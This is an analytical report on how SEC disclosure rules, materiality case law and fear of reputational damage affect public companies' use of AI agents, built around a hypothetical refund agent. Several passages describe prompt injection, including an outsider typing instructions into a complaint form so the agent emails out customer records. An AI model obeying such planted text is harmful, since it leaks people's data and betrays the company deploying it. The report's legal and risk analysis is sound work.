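# How disclosure rules and fear of reputational damage affect public companies' use of AI agents

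## Public companies, AI agents and the claim that disclosure governs them

Public companies in the United States must tell investors about the serious risks they face and report some kinds of bad events soon after they happen. These duties, and the fear of bad publicity that comes with them, affect any company deciding whether to give work to an AI agent, even though lawmakers did not write the duties with AI in mind. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as sending messages, changing records or running code, with limited human approval of each step. If the pressure from disclosure duties and fear of bad publicity is strong enough, it determines which agents companies deploy and what those agents may do, even where no law mentions agents.

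### What public companies file, and who reads it

In everyday speech, a public company is one whose shares anyone can buy, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, emphasizes reporting. According to the SEC's *Public Companies*, an introductory guide for investors, a company must report publicly when it sells securities in a public offering, its investor base reaches a certain size, or it registers voluntarily. A private company of the same size that runs the same agent files none of the reports described below.

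The main filing is Form 10-K, the annual report, which contains audited financial statements and a section of "risk factors" that warns investors of things that could harm the company. Form 10-Q is a shorter, unaudited report for each of the first three quarters of the year. Form 8-K covers major events, such as a bankruptcy or a new chief executive, as they happen. Smaller companies can use lighter versions of the annual and quarterly requirements, as the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024) explains. In May the SEC (2026) proposed letting all companies replace their three quarterly reports with a single semiannual one. This was still only a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026), which is critical of the idea.

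The law forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements in these reports, or from omitting material information that readers need to avoid being misled. Information is "material", roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or vote. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the 10-K. The SEC does not vouch for what companies write, though its staff must review every public company's financial statements at least once every three years, according to the SEC's *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*.

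According to that guide, companies generally use the risk factors section to describe risks, not how they deal with them. So an investor can learn from a 10-K that a retailer's AI agents might make expensive mistakes without learning whether anyone at the retailer checks what those agents do.

Anyone can read the filings for free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. The intended readers are investors, including the managers of the pension plans and mutual funds through which many people own shares. Journalists, competitors, and lawyers looking for grounds to sue can read them too.

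### What an agent can do that a chatbot cannot

Suppose a customer of an online retailer buys a kettle that does not work. A chatbot can explain the refund policy, correctly or incorrectly, but somebody then has to act on the explanation. If the retailer connects the same model to its order database, payment system and email, the result is an agent that can look up the order, judge whether the kettle qualifies for a refund, send the money, close the case and write to the customer.

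If the chatbot misreads the policy, it gives the customer wrong information, but an employee may well notice before any money moves. The agent pays out the money itself, and it will repeat the mistake for the next customer with the same problem. An agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day and gets 1% of them wrong makes about 7,300 bad decisions a year. Outsiders can also exploit the agent through prompt injection, which means placing text where an AI system will read it so that the system follows the outsider's instructions. The complaint form is an obvious place to put such text.

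The retailer could keep the agent but cap its refunds at $50, require an employee to approve larger ones, or let it read orders but not access payments. To govern agents, outside pressure would have to change decisions like these.

Estimates of how many large companies run agents depend heavily on who runs the survey and how they ask. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest current figure from a large survey, which the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June. McKinsey defined agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow" and asked about chatbots separately. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at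 22%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, the respondents were describing their own employers, and the $1 billion group includes private companies as well as public ones, so I would treat 40% as a rough guide to large public companies.

Agents are less widely used within those organisations than the headline number might suggest, because one heavily used agent in the IT department is enough for a company to count. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), put agent deployment in 2025 in the single digits across nearly all business functions. Official statistics mostly count AI of any kind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance were using AI around the turn of the year, but it did not separate out agents. Agents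 are therefore common enough at large companies for the question to matter, and companies probably have yet to make most of their decisions about where to allow them.

### Three pressures

A company that thinks its use of AI poses a material risk must tell investors in its risk factors, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In 2025, 83% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 disclosed AI as a risk, up from 12% in 2023, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges*. But a company can meet this duty by adding a paragraph to its filing, without changing the agent. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins called risk factors "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". When he supported extending them to annual reports in 2005, he and his colleagues expected two or three pages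 on what worried management most. The section is now one of the longest in the average 10-K, and Atkins wondered whether its main purpose is to inform investors or to protect companies in court.

The duty to report incidents is narrower and applies after an incident has happened. The best-known example is Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which gives a company four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that the incident is material. The company makes that decision itself, and many agent failures have nothing to do with cybersecurity. LexBlog reports that industry associations have asked the SEC to rescind the rule or narrow it significantly, so it may not last in its present form.

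A company can lose trust without filing anything. A customer posts a screenshot, a former employee talks to a reporter, or an embarrassing email turns up in a lawsuit. No materiality threshold applies, so the sum of money at stake can be tiny, and private companies face this pressure too. Companies at least say that they worry about it. The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, which covers filings available by August 2025, found that 38% of S&P 500 companies cited reputational harm from AI, making it the most cited AI risk. Forty-two companies specifically cited mistakes by consumer-facing AI, a category that would include a refund agent.

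Disclosure rules and fear of reputational damage can push a company in opposite directions. An executive who fears bad publicity has a reason to conceal a failure, which the duty to report is meant to prevent.

### De facto governance, AI law and company principles

De facto governance means that rules or pressures not designed for a technology still control how it is used. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act was written for AI. The Conference Board found that companies often mention the Act in their risk factors because of its strict requirements for high-risk systems, its conformity assessments (checks that a system meets the legal requirements) and its penalties.

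AI law can protect anyone the system might hurt, whereas securities disclosure rules protect investors. If the refund agent instead wrongly refused refunds to customers who were owed them, those customers would lose money and shareholders would gain slightly until somebody noticed. Disclosure rules give the company a reason to care about those customers only to the extent that their treatment could hurt investors, for example through a lawsuit or a scandal.

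A company writes its own voluntary principles and can drop them when they become inconvenient. ISS-Corporate found that only 24% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI frameworks or policies in 2025, and 22% disclosed board oversight of AI. Principles gain some legal force once a company describes them to investors, because the ban on misleading statements covers that description.

Atkins thinks some disclosure rules govern conduct, and he objects to this "regulation by shaming". His examples are "comply or explain" rules about boards of directors, which he says are disclosure provisions "in theory" but "can operate as mandates" in practice. A company without a nominating committee, for instance, must explain why its board thinks that is appropriate. He suggests that many companies would rather set up the committee than look deficient, whether or not they need one.

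Atkins is arguing for lighter rules, so he has some reason to play up the burden of the current ones. Still, the claim about AI agents depends on the mechanism he describes. But his examples are much more specific than the general duty to warn. A company that must explain why it has no nominating committee knows exactly what to do to avoid embarrassment. The risk factor rule requires a company to disclose material risks but lets it choose whether to limit what its agents can do or only describe the risks.

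### The claim as five premises

Spelled out, the claim that disclosure and reputation govern AI agents is a chain:

1. When agents fail, the failures become disclosable, or they become public by some other route.
2. Publicity costs the company.
3. The people who approve agents anticipate that cost.
4. They change what they deploy because of it.
5. The change reduces harm instead of hiding it.

Each premise can fail separately, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next. For example, the fact that 83% of large companies warn about AI shows that somebody, probably in the legal department, has thought about the risk, but not that anyone took payment access away from an agent. The whole argument is also less likely to hold than any single premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument only about 33%.

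The refund agent shows how the breaks might happen. Its failures may never become public. If all 7,300 bad decisions in a year are overpayments averaging $80, the retailer loses $584,000, less than 0.01% of sales for a company with $10 billion in annual sales. Customers who were overpaid are unlikely to complain. If the story does become public, people may find it funny for a day and keep shopping there.

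Even serious harm to a company won't change a manager's decision to use an AI agent if other people bear the consequences. The manager who approves the agent may answer for the cost of handling complaints, while the legal department or the manager's successor deals with any scandal. Some companies may also not know what AI they are running. In June 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that larger businesses were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how extensively they used AI.

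Some managers see the risk and go ahead anyway, because the savings are large or a competitor has already done it. Others may formally restrict agents while employees keep using unapproved tools, a practice known as shadow AI. The ONS found that 55% of employees reported using AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. The two surveys measure different things, so the gap doesn't show how much shadow AI exists, though it is consistent with some.

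The last premise is probably the hardest to check. A worried retailer could require a person to approve every refund over $50, which would prevent some of the harm. It could also keep fewer records of what the agent does, or settle complaints on condition that the customer stays silent. With any of these, the public would hear about fewer failures, so an outsider who only counted news stories and filings couldn't tell which the retailer had done.

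## When an agent's failure is material to investors

The claim that disclosure governs agents assumes that companies must disclose some of their agents' failures. For US public companies, whether a failure must be disclosed depends mostly on whether it is material, a term the Supreme Court defined decades before companies deployed AI agents. The same test determines what belongs in the risk factors and when the four-day period for reporting a cybersecurity incident starts.

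### The reasonable investor

The standard for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC and wanted to buy the whole business, so the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. A shareholder sued because the statement left out, among other things, that National's president also chaired TSC's board. An appeals court sided with the shareholder, holding that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

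The Supreme Court found "might" too low a standard. A fact is material only if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder's decision. In other words, it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. Nobody has to prove that it would have changed a vote. The Court worried that under a looser test, managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It also did not find the missing fact about the chairman obviously material, because the statement already said that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated half its directors.

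The same reasoning applies to the refund agent. Another month of wrong refunds adds nothing to the mix of information investors have if the retailer has already told them that the agent gets about 1% of refunds wrong, but it might add a good deal if the retailer has told them that the agent is almost never wrong.

Most of the worry about agents concerns events that have not happened yet. The leading case on when such events are material is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was in merger talks, then agreed to sell itself for $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold after the denials sued. Basic argued that talks are immaterial until the parties agree on price and structure, partly because investors might read too much into early discussions. The Court rejected this, quoting an appeals court's remark that accepting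 the argument would mean treating investors as "nitwits". It held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on the probability that the event will happen, balanced against how much it would matter to the company. Merger talks can therefore become material early, even when the deal will probably fall through, because a merger is the most important event that can happen to a small company.

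The Court gave no formula for this balance, though people sometimes multiply the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose an agent with access to the payment system has a 5% chance of losing $200 million over the next year, at a company that earns $100 million annually. The expected loss is $10 million, a tenth of a year's profit. An investor would still probably want to know that one mistake could cost the company two years of profit.

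The Court also refused to name any single fact that always settles whether information is material, and it left most close cases to juries. A company therefore can't be sure in advance which agent failures are material, and somebody may challenge its judgment years later, once the consequences are known.

### Silence and half-truths

A company must disclose a material fact only if a rule requires it or if leaving it out would make something the company has said misleading.

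The main rule on risks is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what filings must contain. It requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its securities speculative or risky, and to explain how each one affects the company. Generic risks that apply to any business go at the end under their own heading. Item 105 covers risks, so it doesn't require a log of past agent errors. Item 303 comes closer to covering such errors, because it requires companies to disclose known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales or income. An agent's refund errors could become such a trend if they doubled every quarter, even before they caused a serious loss.

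Breaking one of these rules does not necessarily give investors a case. *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2024, concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a type of fuel oil with a sulfur content of around 3%. The United Nations' shipping agency had adopted a 0.5% cap, to take effect in 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss it. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were contracting for less storage, its shares fell 41%. Investors sued under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to mention the cap.

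The Court ruled unanimously that this was not enough. The part of Rule 10b-5 at issue bans lies and also half-truths, which are true as far as they go but leave out critical qualifying information. It does not ban pure omissions, where a company says nothing on the subject. A missing Item 303 disclosure can support a private suit under that part of the rule only if the omission makes something the company did say misleading.

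So a retailer that never mentions its refund agent has little to fear from investors under this rule, but one that writes "our employees review payments made by AI agents", when they review only refunds above $50, has told a half-truth. The SEC can still punish pure omissions that break its own rules, and investors can sue over required facts missing from a registration statement, the document a company files when it offers securities to the public. For ordinary annual reports, though, the ruling makes it safer to say nothing about controls on agents than to describe them loosely. If agents pose a material risk, Item 105 requires the company to disclose that risk, and the disclosure can itself be a half-truth.

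### Calling a risk hypothetical after it has happened

Risk factors tend to say that something "may" or "could" happen. In December 2014 hackers broke into Yahoo and stole personal data relating to hundreds of millions of accounts. According to the SEC's (2018) settlement announcement, Yahoo's security team knew within days that Russian hackers had taken what the team called the company's "crown jewels". Yahoo's filings during this time thoroughly described the damage that a data breach could do. Arnall Golden Gregory's law firm note *Altaba/Yahoo Agrees to Pay $35 Million Penalty* (2018) reports that the SEC saw this wording as a problem once a material breach had occurred, because it suggested that a breach was only a possibility. Yahoo, by then renamed Altaba, paid $35 million without admitting or denying the charges.

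Pearson, a British educational publisher, paid $1 million in 2021 to settle a similar SEC case, also without admitting or denying the findings. It had described a data breach as a hypothetical risk in a 2019 report, even though hackers had stolen millions of student records in 2018.

The case that went furthest in court concerns Facebook. Its employees noticed in September 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, was receiving vast amounts of user data, and in December an executive told the firm that it had broken Facebook's rules. Facebook's 10-K of February 2017 still warned that improper access to user data "could" harm its business and reputation. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2023) that shareholders had adequately alleged that the warning was misleading, because "that exact risk had already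 transpired". The court reached this conclusion even though Facebook didn't yet know how much its reputation would suffer. It relied on its earlier ruling against Alphabet, Google's parent, which had repeated a warning about privacy concerns after its staff discovered a bug that had put users' data at risk for three years.

One judge dissented from this part of the ruling, arguing that Facebook had never claimed to be free of significant breaches and that the shareholders had not shown it knew of any damage to its business. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF) had filed a brief supporting Facebook, and WLF's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) objects that the ruling will make companies disclose immaterial past incidents and confuse investors. The Justice Department supported the shareholders, arguing that risk factors can falsely imply that the risks haven't yet materialized. The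 justices agreed to hear the case, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) dismissed it without deciding anything. The ruling therefore stands in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and much of the technology industry.

The case is ongoing. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the risk factor claims proceed only where they concern Cambridge Analytica's initial misuse of the data. Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through "risk factors buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". The judge answered that the purpose of these filings is to inform the market. These rulings decide only whether the shareholders have alleged enough to continue, not whether Facebook committed fraud.

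Suppose a company warns that its AI agents "may take incorrect actions that harm our business" a month after one of them sent a large sum to the wrong accounts. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the "may" could mislead investors even if no customer has left and the press hasn't reported the error. One wrong refund on a small purchase would not have the same effect, because the Supreme Court held in *Basic* that a false or incomplete statement is not enough for liability if the fact in question is insignificant. The warning also has to match the event. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claims over Facebook's warnings about security breaches because the shareholders had not alleged that those risks had come true. By the same logic, a warning that hackers could hijack the company's agents wouldn't become false because an agent made an ordinary mistake.

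Investors must also show that the company meant to deceive them or was deliberately reckless. In March 2017, a Facebook spokesperson told reporters that the company's investigation had found nothing to suggest wrongdoing. Shareholders lost their claim over that statement because they had shown only that the spokesperson *should* have known better. Investors may also struggle to win if the lawyers who write a 10-K have never heard about an agent's mistake, which gives companies some reason not to look very hard for mistakes.

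In its case against Yahoo, the SEC found that the company lacked procedures to make sure that its security team's reports of breaches were properly assessed for disclosure, and that it hadn't told its auditors or outside lawyers about the breach when working out what it had to disclose. A company that takes the case seriously would need a way for the people who run an agent to report bad failures to the people who write the filings. That would change how the company works, probably for the better, but it wouldn't require anyone to restrict the agent.

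Rewording the warning is much easier. Conventus Law advises companies not to present risks as hypothetical in their risk factors when those risks have already occurred. "Our agents have made errors and may do so again" would often be enough, though not always. Facebook had told investors that hacking and malware had affected its systems in the past, and the Ninth Circuit still found that it hadn't meaningfully acknowledged the data misuse it knew about. WLF probably overstates what the ruling requires, since immaterial incidents remain immaterial. Its prediction about how companies will behave is more plausible, because a lawyer who can't tell whether an incident is material will add the sentence to be safe, and investors learn little from a sentence that every company includes.

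### The same $20 million at two companies

An agent at each of two hypothetical companies makes one error that costs $20 million, such as paying a batch of invoices twice to suppliers who can't return the money.

| | Company with $100 million of annual profit | Company with $50 billion of annual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Loss as a share of annual profit | 20% | 0.04% |
| Time needed to earn it back | 73 days | About 3.5 hours |
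| Loss equal to 5% of annual profit | $5 million | $2.5 billion |

Accountants often use 5% as an initial threshold for materiality. In a 1999 bulletin on errors in financial statements, the SEC's staff accepted this as a starting point but warned companies not to rely on it alone. At the smaller company, the loss is four times the threshold, and a reasonable investor would almost certainly want to know about it. At the larger one, the loss would have to be 125 times as big to reach the threshold, which would take an agent more than 31 million refunds overpaid by $80 each.

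A small loss can still be material. Under *TSC*, courts must consider "all the circumstances", and the SEC staff's bulletin lists several that matter whatever the percentage. A small error may turn a profit into a loss, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, put the company in breach of a regulation or a loan agreement, or conceal something illegal. The $50 billion company might have to disclose its $20 million error if it sells the same agent to customers, because the failure is then evidence of how well the product works. The error might also matter if management has promised large savings from agents and has had to switch them off.

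An event can be far more significant than its direct loss suggests. Cambridge Analytica took data from Facebook rather than money, yet Facebook's market value fell by more than $100 billion in the week after the full story broke in March 2018, presumably in part because users and regulators already distrusted the company. In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for violating a 2012 privacy settlement with the commission.

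Without such circumstances, the companies that use agents most are the least likely to have to disclose any one failure. McKinsey found that large organizations are further ahead in scaling agents. They also have the largest profits, so the same error is a smaller share of their earnings. The size of an error often depends on things unrelated to the size of the company, such as the agent's spending limit or the value of one contract. If a very large company and a mid-sized one ran the same agent with the same permissions and had the same accident, only the mid-sized one might have to tell investors.

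This argument works less well for errors that repeat. If a company 500 times larger runs 500 times as many agents, each with the same error rate, its total losses make up the same share of profit. Many of those agents may also rely on a single model, so one flaw could make them fail together. Under *Basic*'s test, which balances probability and magnitude, that possibility could be material even at a very large company, and it would then belong in the risk factors. But investors would get only a general warning about agents, not an account of what any particular agent did.

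### Whether AI needs disclosure rules of its own

Investors have complained that the current rules produce AI disclosures they can't compare. On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the committee pointed to a "lack of consistency" in what companies disclose. The proposal grew partly out of a 2024 report by Deloitte and the University of Southern California's business school, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate AI Risks Unclear Absent SEC Aid, Agency Advisers Say* (2025).

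FindKnowDo's *SEC IAC to Consider Draft Recommendation on AI Oversight and Disclosure* (2025) quotes the draft. Companies would adopt a definition of "artificial intelligence" and disclose how the board oversees AI deployment, if it does. They would also report how they are deploying AI and, "if material", the effects on internal operations and consumers. According to *SEC Investor Advisory Committee* (2025), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, the committee wanted to fit this guidance into existing parts of Regulation S-K, including Item 303, instead of adding a new item. The committee approved the recommendation "with some dissent", according to Freewritings.law's *Investor Advisory Committee*. Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called it "very helpful" in the SEC's *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025).

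The SEC's chairman disagreed at the same meeting. Atkins (2025) said in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* that the agency should resist "prescriptive disclosure requirements for every 'new thing' that affects a business". In his view, existing rules already require companies to tell investors how AI affects their financial results and when it is a material risk or a material part of their business model. He argued that these rules have lasted because they rest on materiality rather than "ever-expanding checklists".

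The recommendation does not bind the SEC. *SEC Investor Advisory Committee Recommends AI-Related Disclosure Guidelines* (2025), a post on The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, says the recommendation is unlikely to lead to rules or guidance but suggests that companies use it as a guide to good practice. The SEC's own proposals in 2026 have aimed to reduce disclosure.

Atkins has a point about durability, since a rule written in 2023 might have required pages about chatbots and nothing about agents, while the 1976 test applies to both. Disclosures would also be hard to keep consistent if every company wrote its own definition of AI, as the draft allowed. But his argument assumes that all the information investors need about agents passes the materiality test, and the $20 million example shows how much a very large company can leave out under that test.

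The committee's proposal would have closed only part of that gap. It did not ask companies to report individual failures, and it still asked them to report the effects of AI only "if material." The provision on boards may have been the most consequential, because a company with no board oversight of AI would have had to say so or conspicuously omit the subject. If Atkins is right that "comply or explain" rules can work as mandates, the proposal could have changed how companies govern agents, even though it formally covered only disclosure.

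### Harm to people who own no shares

The discussion so far has used financial materiality, under which an agent's failure counts only to the extent that it matters to investors. Under double materiality, a company must also report its significant effects on people and the environment, even if they never affect its profits. The best-known law to require this is the European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022, although European lawmakers have since cut the number of companies it covers. Under its standards, companies judge harm to people by how grave, how widespread and how hard to put right it is, and, if the harm hasn't happened yet, also by how likely it is.

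Suppose the $20 million error goes the other way, and an agent wrongly refuses $80 refunds to 250,000 customers. Under financial materiality, the $50 billion company can probably ignore this unless it expects a lawsuit or a scandal. Under double materiality, both companies would have to consider whether the harm to customers is serious enough to report, because that harm is the same whatever the company's profits.

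One argument for financial materiality is that securities law exists for investors, so legislators who want to protect customers from bad agents should pass a law about customers or agents. PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech* (2025) excerpts a speech of 2 December 2025 in which Atkins said that interest groups, politicians and at times the SEC itself had "weaponized the disclosure regime" to advance "social and political agendas". Financial materiality is also easier to apply. A court can ask what a reasonable investor would want to know, and can use share prices as some evidence. There is no equally settled way to decide which harms a reasonable outsider would consider important, so companies held to that standard might bury investors in trivial information, as the Court feared in 1976.

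Supporters of double materiality can reply that harm to other people often becomes harm to investors later. Cambridge Analytica's misuse of data affected Facebook's users years before it affected Facebook's share price, and a report on harm to users might have warned investors as well. Large funds that own shares in nearly every company also have a financial reason to care about harm that one company imposes on others. But many agent failures will never hurt the company that caused them. The argument for disclosing those failures has to rest on the interests of the people harmed, and US securities law gives those people no right to be told.

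## Cyber-incident reporting rules applied to AI agents

Investors learn most of what they know about a company from quarterly and annual reports, which may come out months after an AI agent fails. But a company must report a material cybersecurity incident within days of deciding that it is material, so an agent failure that counts as one can become public quickly and in the company's own words. The SEC defined what counts as a cybersecurity incident in 2023, before most companies used agents.

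### From discovery to filing

The SEC (2023) adopted its cybersecurity disclosure rule, Release 33-11216, after concluding that companies were still under-reporting incidents despite guidance in 2011 and 2018. Most companies had to comply with the incident-reporting requirement from 18 December 2023, and smaller companies got another 180 days.

Suppose the retailer's security team discovers that the refund agent has been emailing customer records to a stranger. The four-day clock starts only when the retailer decides that the incident is material. The retailer must use the same materiality test as for any other fact, and must decide "without unreasonable delay". The SEC had proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but softened the wording after companies objected that they would have to decide before they knew enough.

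The SEC gave examples of unreasonable delay. A board committee can't put off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. A company can't rewrite its procedures during an incident to give itself more time to assess the severity, or to change which incidents reach the executives who decide on disclosure. It also can't wait for a complete investigation if it already knows intruders reached its most important systems. Still, the SEC expected that most companies would be unable to make the decision on the same day they discovered an incident.

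The SEC declined to set a dollar threshold because some harm is hard to quantify. When deciding whether an incident is material, a company has to consider direct costs, damage to its reputation, customer relationships and competitiveness, and the chance of lawsuits or investigations. If the retailer thinks many customers would leave once they heard about the leak, that is a reason to classify the leak as material and therefore disclose it.

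If the retailer decides on Wednesday that the leak is material, its Form 8-K is due the following Tuesday. The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or reasonably likely material impact on the company. The SEC also proposed requiring companies to say whether they had fixed the problem and whether anyone had stolen data, but it dropped both requirements after commenters argued that such details would help attackers. Companies can also leave out technical information if disclosing it would hamper their response. So the retailer might report that an outsider obtained customer records without saying that an AI agent sent them, unless the agent's role would matter to investors.

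If the retailer doesn't yet know the impact, it must say so, then amend the filing within four business days of finding out. Outsiders can't check whether companies meet this second deadline. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), a law firm's review of recent filings, found that companies don't state when they learned the new information.

A company can delay its report if the US Attorney General tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay lasts up to 30 days and can be extended by another 30. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add a final 60 days on national security grounds, and the SEC can consider requests for further delay. This exception might help a defense contractor whose agent has leaked weapon designs, but it is unlikely to help a retailer. The SEC refused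 to let companies wait merely because an attack was ongoing.

All of this assumes that somebody notices the leak and reports it to management. Hinton (2026), in *Adopted, Not Rehearsed*, reports on a survey of more than 1,800 security professionals by ISACA, an association for security and IT audit professionals. In the survey, 64% said their teams had never rehearsed an AI incident, and 48% said their organization had no written plan for one or that they didn't know whether it did. An ordinary data-breach plan may work well enough once the team knows about a leak. Noticing the leak is probably harder, because an email from a hijacked refund agent can look much like the thousands of legitimate emails the agent sends.

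### The annual description

The same rule created Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which applies even to companies that have had no incidents. Each year a company must describe its processes, "if any", for assessing and managing material cybersecurity risks, including whether it has processes to oversee risks from outside suppliers. It must also describe the board's oversight and management's role, and say whether cybersecurity risks have materially affected the business or are reasonably likely to. A company whose agents could leak important data should consider them when writing this description, but it doesn't have to list the agents or their permissions.

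Companies told the SEC that the proposed version would push them to organize their security around the disclosure form. The SEC replied that the purpose was "to inform investors, not to influence whether and how companies manage" these risks. A rule can change conduct even when that isn't its purpose, as Atkins argues about nominating committees. But the SEC removed some of the provisions most likely to change conduct. One would have made companies say whether past incidents had led them to change their policies or technology. Another would have made them disclose any cybersecurity expertise on the board, which critics said would pressure companies to appoint experts.

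The SEC may narrow Item 106 further. Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested streamlining it, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited comments on how to refocus all of Regulation S-K on material information.

### Item 8.01 and the number of filings

In the first months of the new rule, some companies used Item 1.05 to report incidents they had not found to be material, perhaps because filing seemed safer than staying silent. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who then ran the SEC division that reviews company filings, encouraged companies to report incidents that were immaterial, or whose materiality they had not yet determined, under a different part of the form instead, such as Item 8.01, a voluntary category for "other events". He said in *Disclosure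 of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (Gerding, 2024) that investors might otherwise mistake minor incidents for serious ones.

The statement has no legal force, and Gerding stressed that he didn't want to discourage voluntary reports. A company that files under Item 8.01 before deciding whether an incident is material must still make that decision without unreasonable delay. If it then finds the incident material, it has four business days to file again under Item 1.05. If an incident is so serious that a company can tell it is material before knowing its impact, Gerding said, the company should report it under Item 1.05 from the start.

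Companies followed the advice. Debevoise's *Lessons Learned* (2025), a law firm's review of the rule's first year or so, found that the number of companies using Item 8.01 rose from six before the statement to 28 after it. By then, 26 companies had used Item 1.05, but only nine of them had identified a material impact.

In the latest count, which runs to 21 May 2026, 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05 and 50 under Item 8.01, including five that had filed under both, according to a Debevoise update summarized by ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a website on regulatory compliance. That is about one company a month under Item 1.05, the mandatory item. If Debevoise counted the same way both times, only about three companies first filed under Item 1.05 after early 2025.

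Few of the incidents that companies reported under Item 8.01 later became Item 1.05 filings. Perhaps most of the incidents were minor. Companies may also be using the voluntary item to show openness while avoiding a formal finding that an incident was material, and the counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. A low number doesn't prove evasion. One commenter on the SEC's proposal cited a 2022 study that found less than 1% of breaches to be material.

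British figures give some idea of how many incidents fall below the threshold. The UK's privacy regulator recorded 1,371 cyber incidents between July and September 2026, or 457 a month (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). The comparison is rough, because the British count includes private companies and other organizations of all kinds, and the trigger for reporting there is risk to people whose data has leaked. But it suggests that counting SEC filings would be a very poor way to find out how often agents leak data.

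### What counts as a cybersecurity incident

The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an "unauthorized occurrence", or a series of related ones, that takes place on a company's information systems or is "conducted through" them. It counts only if it "jeopardizes" the systems, or the information they hold, in at least one of three ways: confidentiality, integrity or availability.

In security, confidentiality means that only the right people can see information, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that people can use it when they need to. The refund agent could damage all three by emailing an order history to the wrong person, overwriting the customer's address or deleting the account. Because the definition uses the word "jeopardizes", an incident can qualify before it causes any harm. Many commenters wanted the definition to require actual harm,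 but the SEC kept the word because a company may be able to see serious harm coming. For example, a firm whose trade secrets are stolen may not suffer until the thief sells them. The materiality test then excludes trivial cases.

"Information systems" covers electronic resources that the company owns or uses. Many commenters wanted to replace "used" with something like "operated" or "controlled", which would have excluded systems belonging to suppliers. The SEC refused because the change would have let a company escape the rule by contracting out all its technology. The word "used" matters for agents because most companies rent the underlying model from an AI provider and run it on somebody else's computers.

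The word "unauthorized" fits a hacker well but is harder to apply to an AI agent, which usually makes its mistakes while using access that the company gave it. One commenter asked whether the definition included accidents, such as chance outages, that involved no malicious actor. The SEC answered that, in general, "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence". In its example, a company that accidentally exposes customer data to people who aren't authorized to see it would have to assess whether the exposure was material, even if it found no sign of malice.

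The SEC dropped a proposal to make companies track unrelated immaterial incidents in case they became material together. Related incidents still count as a single incident, for instance when several attackers exploit the same vulnerability. If 40 people separately discover the sentence that makes the refund agent send out customer records, the retailer should consider the total damage from all 40 leaks.

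### Five agent failures

The clearest case of a cybersecurity incident involving an AI agent is a leak through prompt injection. For example, an outsider types instructions into a retailer's complaint form, and the retailer's refund agent emails back a list of customers' names and addresses. The retailer authorized the agent to read customer records and send email, but nobody authorized the outsider to receive the records. This is a cybersecurity incident because the disclosure was unauthorized, happened through systems the retailer uses, and made the list no longer confidential. If the list contains 500 names, though, the retailer will almost certainly decide that the incident is immaterial.

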